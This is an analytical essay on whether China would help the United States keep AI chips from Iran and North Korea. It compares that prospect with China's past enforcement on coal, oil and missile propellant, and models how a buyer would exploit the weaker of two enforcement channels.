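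The officials spoke anonymously and released no documents. They did not say whether the tools came from the United States. If they did, the shipments would probably have broken American sanctions. The officials also had a motive to accuse SMIC, because Washington was at war with Iran and had spent years trying to hold back China's chip industry. But officials often stay anonymous when they discuss secret intelligence, so the missing names are a reason to be cautious about the story, not to dismiss it.

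After a report that the chipmaker SMIC was supplying Iran, China's foreign ministry accused the media of publishing "false information", according to The Star's *China blasts 'false' news after report says chipmaker SMIC supplying Iran* (2026). Spokesman Lin Jian's actual answer was vaguer. He said he was not familiar with the specific situation and complained of recent reports that "seem right but instead are wrong", according to The Truth International. The ministry had said much the same about missile propellant the previous autumn. SMIC did not immediately respond to Reuters.

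The allegation against SMIC seems to have had little effect. The timeline kept by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission mentions it once, in March, and not again through the end of August. The timeline lists several later rounds of American sanctions on Chinese companies for helping Iran, including suppliers of satellite images and carbon fibre, but SMIC is not among those named. Washington may have lacked evidence it could publish, or it may have avoided a fight over China's largest chipmaker before the May summit. SMIC was also already on an American trade blacklist, although the Treasury could still have cut it off from dollar payments.

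If the allegation is true, the tools were probably for simple chips. The most advanced processors require lithography machines that SMIC has trouble buying, so it would be odd for the company to give any away. Missiles and drones mostly use older chips, which Iran could more plausibly learn to make. The allegation is therefore stronger evidence of China's willingness to supply Iran's arms industry than of Iran's access to AI. It also shows that an agreement would have to cover chipmaking tools as well as chips.

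The shipments may have been legal under UN rules when they started. The UN's controls on missile goods for Iran had lapsed in 2023, so until September 2025 their legality would have depended mainly on whether the tools served the nuclear programme. After that, it depends on whether snapback was valid.

The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reportedly receiving dual-use components, military intelligence from China* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on Iranian customs data, that about 1,300 shipments of dual-use components and chemicals went from China to Iran's defence ministry. The report is less specific than the account from two unnamed officials, but customs entries are stronger evidence if the data are genuine. With the defence ministry as the recipient, Chinese exporters could hardly claim they thought the buyer was civilian, unless the papers they saw named someone else.

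### What Huawei makes and sells abroad

Huawei does not publish production figures for its Ascend chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the US Commerce Department, told Congress that the company could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would go to buyers in China. Three months later Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. That plan is now more than a year old, and Huawei may have missed or exceeded it. A 910C is rated to do roughly four-fifths as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H200, the best chip Washington lets China buy.

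Chinese companies want most of this output themselves. Huawei's Eric Xu said in the autumn that Ascend chips had overtaken Nvidia's in sales within China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He has an interest, though, in saying that American controls work.

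Shortages at home limit bulk exports, but they would not prevent a small shipment to a friendly government. If Huawei met its production plan, 10,000 chips would be less than 2 per cent of a year's output of the 910C. They would match the raw computing power of the 25,000 older Nvidia chips that OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-4 in 2022. A target state would also need engineers, fast connections between the chips and compatible software, so it would probably get much less out of the hardware than OpenAI did.

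Huawei is looking for foreign customers despite demand at home. In June it was considering deploying its Ascend chips in Latin America (Patrick, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*, 2026), and by September it was exploring Malaysia and Egypt (The Straits Times, *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, 2026). A newer chip, the Ascend 960, is due to go on sale in 2027.

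Malaysia is the most advanced case. Its government is considering the 910C for a $494 million project to keep national data under domestic control. Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project* reports that this would be the first known time a foreign government has chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones. Wang (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*, notes that Malaysia had not announced a supplier and that the number of chips was unclear. At an assumed price of $25,000 per chip, the whole budget would buy about 20,000 chips, or a little over 3 per cent of the planned output.

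None of these prospective customers is a target state. But Chinese chips in Malaysia or Egypt could be resold, as Nvidia's have been. China would then have to police what foreign buyers do with its goods, a practice it has long objected to when Washington does it. The United States has warned that using these Ascend chips could breach American export controls, and *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) describes Malaysia's interest as defiance of that warning. Beijing would want to be sure that a list of target states could not be expanded to close such markets to Huawei.

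### What North Korea and Iran already have

Public evidence of AI hardware in North Korea or Iran is thin and mostly concerns chips far weaker than those in large data centres. In 2025 a think tank run by South Korea's spy agency reported that North Korean researchers had used an Nvidia GeForce card, a type made for video games. A January 2024 study by 38 North found that some North Korean AI researchers had worked with colleagues at Chinese institutions. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described an Nvidia Jetson, a small computer for running AI models, inside an Iranian-designed drone.

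A controller that fits in a drone is harder to restrict than a chip for training large models. Shops sell millions of Jetsons and GeForce cards to hobbyists, and no licensing system could track each one. The proposals for joint denial concentrate on data-centre chips, which few companies make and which cost tens of thousands of dollars each.

UN sanctions already ban the supply of AI chips to North Korea. Resolution 2397 forbids supplying it with machinery and electrical goods under chapters 84 and 85 of the international customs code, which include computers and processors respectively. China voted for the resolution in 2017 and does not dispute that it is still in force. A new agreement between Washington and Beijing would therefore add ways to check compliance and enforce the ban, but almost no new obligations for China towards North Korea.

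China's recent enforcement of this ban is discouraging. Smartphones also come under chapter 85, and Chinese ones have become common in Pyongyang. Beijing seems to restrict exports of industrial machinery more tightly than those of consumer goods, and it might treat AI servers as industrial machinery, though nothing in the customs code would require it to.

Iran faces no comparable ban. The UN lists cover nuclear and missile goods, so even if snapback was valid, a general-purpose AI chip would fall under the sanctions mainly through the catch-all clause. China would have to accept a new restriction on Iran, even though it considers the matter closed at the Security Council.

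### How chips compare with coal, oil and missile goods

The values below are rough, and the figure for chips uses the same assumed price of $25,000.

| | Coal and oil | Missile parts and propellant | AI chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Danger to the target's government if China stops the trade | Possibly serious | Small in peacetime | Small in peacetime |
| Value to Chinese companies | About $1 billion of North Korean coal in 2015; $4–5 billion a year saved on Iranian oil | Probably millions of dollars | $250 million for 10,000 chips |
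| Chinese companies to police | Hundreds of importers; many small refineries | Many small traders, some state companies | A few designers and manufacturers, but many resellers |
| Ease of hiding the goods | Hard | Easy for parts, hard for thousands of tonnes of chemicals | Easy in transit, harder once in use |
| Ways to do without the goods | Other suppliers or fuels | Drawings and foreign experts | Rented computing and downloaded models |

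China's fear that North Korea might collapse hardly applies to chips, since North Korea has got by without large AI data centres. China would also lose little revenue from a ban, because selling 10,000 chips to a target state would add around 0.2 per cent to Huawei's 2024 revenue of about $118 billion. On these two points alone, China ought to find a chip ban easier to keep than the coal ban it enforced in 2017 and 2018.

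But the missile propellant was worth far less than the coal, and China let it through. The 2,000 tonnes that Iran received in the autumn of 2025 probably cost a few million dollars at ordinary industrial prices. Chinese officials could have stopped the shipments to please Washington at almost no cost to China's economy. So a low commercial price doesn't predict enforcement. China seems to have given more weight to what Iran would have lost and to its own reluctance to disappoint Iran during a war. If AI chips become as useful to Iran's armed forces as missile propellant, then propellant will be a closer comparison than coal.

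The small number of manufacturers makes enforcement easier. Beijing could require an export licence for every Ascend chip, as it did with rare earths in 2025, and would need to monitor only a few companies at the point of manufacture. After the first sale, the chips pass to server makers, data centres and brokers, who are harder to supervise. A few missing chips would therefore be compatible with an honest effort, but it would be very hard to attribute the loss of several thousand new chips from the same factory to the difficulty of supervision.

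A large shipment of AI chips would be easier to hide than North Korea's coal exports. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips weighs about 130 kilograms, so 10,000 chips and their servers weigh around 160 tonnes and would fit on eight or nine lorries. North Korea's coal exports in 2015 weighed more than 100,000 times as much. Running the chips would be harder to hide than moving them, since 10,000 would draw around 15 megawatts, about half of 1 per cent of the electricity that South Korea's statistics office estimates North Korea generates. Satellite images might show the cooling equipment and power lines, although a target state could spread the chips over many small sites if it wanted to run models rather than train a large one.

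### Computing without the chips

A customer in Pyongyang can use AI chips without owning them, by renting computing time over the internet from a data centre in China or Malaysia. The UN resolutions on North Korea ban the supply and transfer of goods. Renting computing time moves no goods across a border, so the ban on electrical equipment probably does not cover it.

China has some of the means to police cloud access to AI chips. Its law requires internet companies to record their users' real identities, and a cloud company could check those records against a list of prohibited customers. But North Korean programmers use false identities to earn their living, and a Chinese front company could open the account for them. China told the UN panel that it could not trace companies without their Chinese names, and it might say the same about cloud customers.

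Open-weight models are a larger gap. Their developers publish the trained parameters, and anyone can download and run them. Chinese companies have released many of the most capable ones. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. A server with eight H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of fast memory, so one server can run the model. Stopping 99 per cent of a 10,000-chip order would still leave a target state with 100 chips, enough for twelve such servers.

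Chip denial would still limit how much a target state could do with AI. A state with twelve servers can run a good model for a hacking team, but it cannot train a leading model of its own or run hundreds of thousands of copies at once. That limit may be worth an agreement, but the agreement would do little to prevent a single AI-assisted attack unless China and the United States also restricted the publication of dangerous models. Beijing has presented openly shared AI as its gift to developing countries and would find that harder to give up than a few thousand chip sales.

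### A buyer with two routes

How much does it matter if one partner enforces less well than the other? Take a target state that orders 10,000 chips and can buy them through two channels. One stops 90 per cent of shipments and the other stops 50 per cent. All these numbers are invented. If the buyer sends a share *s* of the order through the weaker channel, the number that arrives is

10,000 × [0.1 × (1 − *s*) + 0.5 × *s*] = 1,000 + 4,000*s*

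An even split (*s* = 0.5) delivers 3,000 chips. A buyer who learns which channel is weaker will send everything through it (*s* = 1) and receive 5,000. The next table shows what happens when either partner improves.

| Strong channel stops | Weak channel stops | Arrivals with an even split | Arrivals when the buyer picks the weaker channel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0% | 5,500 | 10,000 |
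| 90% | 50% | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| 99% | 50% | 2,550 | 5,000 |
| 90% | 60% | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| 90% | 90% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Once the buyer adapts, only better enforcement in the weaker channel reduces the number of chips that arrive. If China is the weaker partner, American inspectors would do more good by helping Chinese customs than by tightening controls at home. The first row supports working with an imperfect partner, provided the United States gives up nothing important in return, because moving from no enforcement to 50 per cent halves the number of chips that arrive.

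China may not be the weaker partner in controlling American chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted AI chips into China in 2024. American lawmakers are now asking whether officials mishandled an investigation of Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Megaspeed reportedly made $12 billion of deals with Nvidia, and some of the chips may have gone to China. If smugglers bring chips into China on this scale, brokers there could resell some to North Korea.

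The simple model assumes that the weaker channel can supply any number of chips. If it has only 4,000 to sell, the buyer orders all 4,000 and receives 2,000, then tries the stronger channel for the other 6,000 and receives 600. Scarcity cuts the total from 5,000 to 2,600 without any better policing. Chinese demand for Ascend chips could create this scarcity for a few years, but the effect will fade as output grows.

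The chips may also differ in quality. If each chip from the weaker channel does only 80 per cent of the work of an American chip, 5,000 of them do the work of 4,000 American chips, and the buyer would still prefer that channel. At these interception rates, the weaker channel remains the better choice unless each of its chips does less than a fifth of the work of an American one.

A buyer can also order more chips to replace those it loses. To receive about 10,000, it would have to order 20,000 through the weak channel or 100,000 through the strong one. If chips sell for $25,000 each and the buyer loses its money when a shipment is stopped, each delivered chip costs $50,000 through the weak channel and $250,000 through the strong one. North Korean hackers have stolen billions of dollars, so a doubled price might not deter Pyongyang, but a tenfold increase might.

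The most important assumption is that smuggling continues unchanged after a seizure. Suppose the buyer sends ten batches of 1,000 chips through the weak channel, and each batch has a 50 per cent chance of being caught. On average, 5,000 chips get through, but that falls to about 1,000 if police close the whole network the first time they stop a batch. Arresting the seller and shutting the company can therefore do as much as raising the interception rate from 50 to 90 per cent. China has a weak record of closing networks in this way. Li Fangwei's network went on trading for years after the United States had named it, and two companies that supplied missile propellant kept selling after they were sanctioned.

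A fixed rate of 50 per cent doesn't describe China well either. Its coal ban stopped nearly all recorded imports in early 2018, but China stopped few if any of the known propellant cargoes. If Beijing stopped 90 per cent of chips in a good year and 10 per cent in a bad one, its average would be 50 per cent, but a buyer who waited for a bad year would receive 9,000 of the 10,000 chips ordered. Waiting has a drawback, because chips go out of date within a few years. Even so, a partner whose enforcement varies with politics is worse than a steady one with the same average. The agreement would have to keep working when the two governments were quarrelling, which is when China has been most inclined to relax enforcement.

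### What Washington and Beijing discussed in 2026

China and the United States talked about AI several times in 2026. In May they agreed to improve communication about its risks. Their teams then held a dialogue on AI during economic talks on the weekend before the September summit. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

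After the summit the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The dialogue was due to meet again by November. Either government could use such a channel to report a diverted shipment of chips, but nothing published indicates that it covers such shipments. In the case of Li Fangwei, American diplomats had no trouble reaching Chinese officials but lacked a Chinese commitment to act on what they said.

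When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules on AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*). The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved, and the leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

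None of these talks is known to have produced a commitment to deny chips to a third country. The protocol Bessent mentioned in May came closest, but it concerned models and non-state actors.

American export rules address third parties, and one of them gives Chinese companies a part in enforcement. In January 2026 the United States began to review H200 sales to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the exporter to list any remote users who are in Iran, North Korea or six other places, or whose parent company is based there. The exporter must also certify that the Chinese buyer will screen its customers and deny computing power to unauthorised ones, including people the United States has blacklisted.

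This is a small, private version of the arrangement that strategists want between governments. The United States can refuse the next licence if a buyer breaks its word, and similar leverage made the 1997 nuclear bargain work. But Beijing has not agreed to any of it, and the rule does not cover Ascend chips. Bessent also says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s. If he is right, the rule's conditions apply to few chips and deny China little.

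Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington announced a stricter rule on overseas data centres. According to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, the rule is meant to stop companies from countries under American arms embargoes from training advanced models on American chips abroad. More than 20 countries are under such embargoes, including China, Iran and North Korea. The rule also requires licences for sales to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the Commerce Department sees a higher risk of diversion. It took effect on the day Trump and Xi met.

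The rule closes a gap, since renting computing power is one of the easiest ways around a chip ban. It also gives Malaysia and Brazil a new reason to consider Huawei, and it puts China in the same legal category as the countries it would have to help keep from getting AI chips.

### Reasons to expect better of China on chips

The strongest reason to think that China would do more to deny AI chips than its sanctions record suggests is that AI in the wrong hands could hurt China itself. North Korean and Iranian missiles threaten American forces and their allies, but criminals using AI to break into banks could target Shanghai too, and an engineered disease could spread to China. China has acted quickly against foreign crime when its own citizens were the victims, as with the fraud gangs in Myanmar. Xi's appeal for cooperation on AI safety suggests that he sees some of these dangers.

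A new agreement could also avoid the loose drafting behind the disputes over coal and fuel. Negotiators could name the target states in an annex and tie China's cooperation to licences for American chips, which Washington could renew each year.

The danger that China and the United States share comes mainly from terrorists and criminals, who are more likely to download a model or rent a server than to smuggle 10,000 chips. North Korea could build a large data centre, but it has good reason not to attack China, which accounts for nearly all its trade. Chip denial therefore does least for the interest the two countries most plainly share. Better drafting would help with disputes like the one over coal, but it would not have stopped the missile propellant trade, because Chinese officials came to describe that trade as normal.

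### Reasons to expect worse

The opposite argument is that China's best enforcement, the coal ban of 2017 and 2018, happened under conditions that will not exist for chips, because Washington was not trying to keep coal from China. Missile parts are a closer parallel. The United States has generally barred sales of missile technology to China since the sanctions that followed the Tiananmen killings of 1989, while asking China to keep such goods from Iran and North Korea, and Beijing has a poor record of doing so. With AI chips, Chinese officials would again have to turn away customers to help a government that will not sell China its best chips.

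The United States also has fewer threats left. ZTE reformed because it could not make its products without American chips. Huawei has been on an American trade blacklist since 2019 and SMIC since 2020. Both have already lost most of their access to American technology and learned to manage with much less, so they have little reason to fear losing the rest. Washington can still threaten Chinese banks, but Beijing showed in May 2026 that it was ready to order companies to ignore American sanctions.

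Rewards may also work less well. In 1997 China wanted American reactors enough to give up its nuclear trade with Iran. China has ordered few H200s, which Bessent attributes to its efforts to build up its own chipmakers. More advanced chips might be a better inducement, since Xi has asked for looser controls, but they are the ones Washington least wants to sell.

A country can evidently help to deny one technology to others while its partner denies it another. Throughout the Cold War, the United States and its allies kept advanced computers from the Soviet Union through a committee known as CoCom, yet the two superpowers still worked together to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. However, the Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons, whereas China is still trying to catch up in AI chips, the technology it would be asked to withhold.

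For target states such as Iran and North Korea, the pessimistic argument looks stronger for now. That could change if Huawei closes the gap with Nvidia. China would then have its own lead to protect and less reason to resent American controls, which would put it closer to the Soviet position of the 1960s. It would also have many more chips to sell by then, so its enforcement would matter much more.
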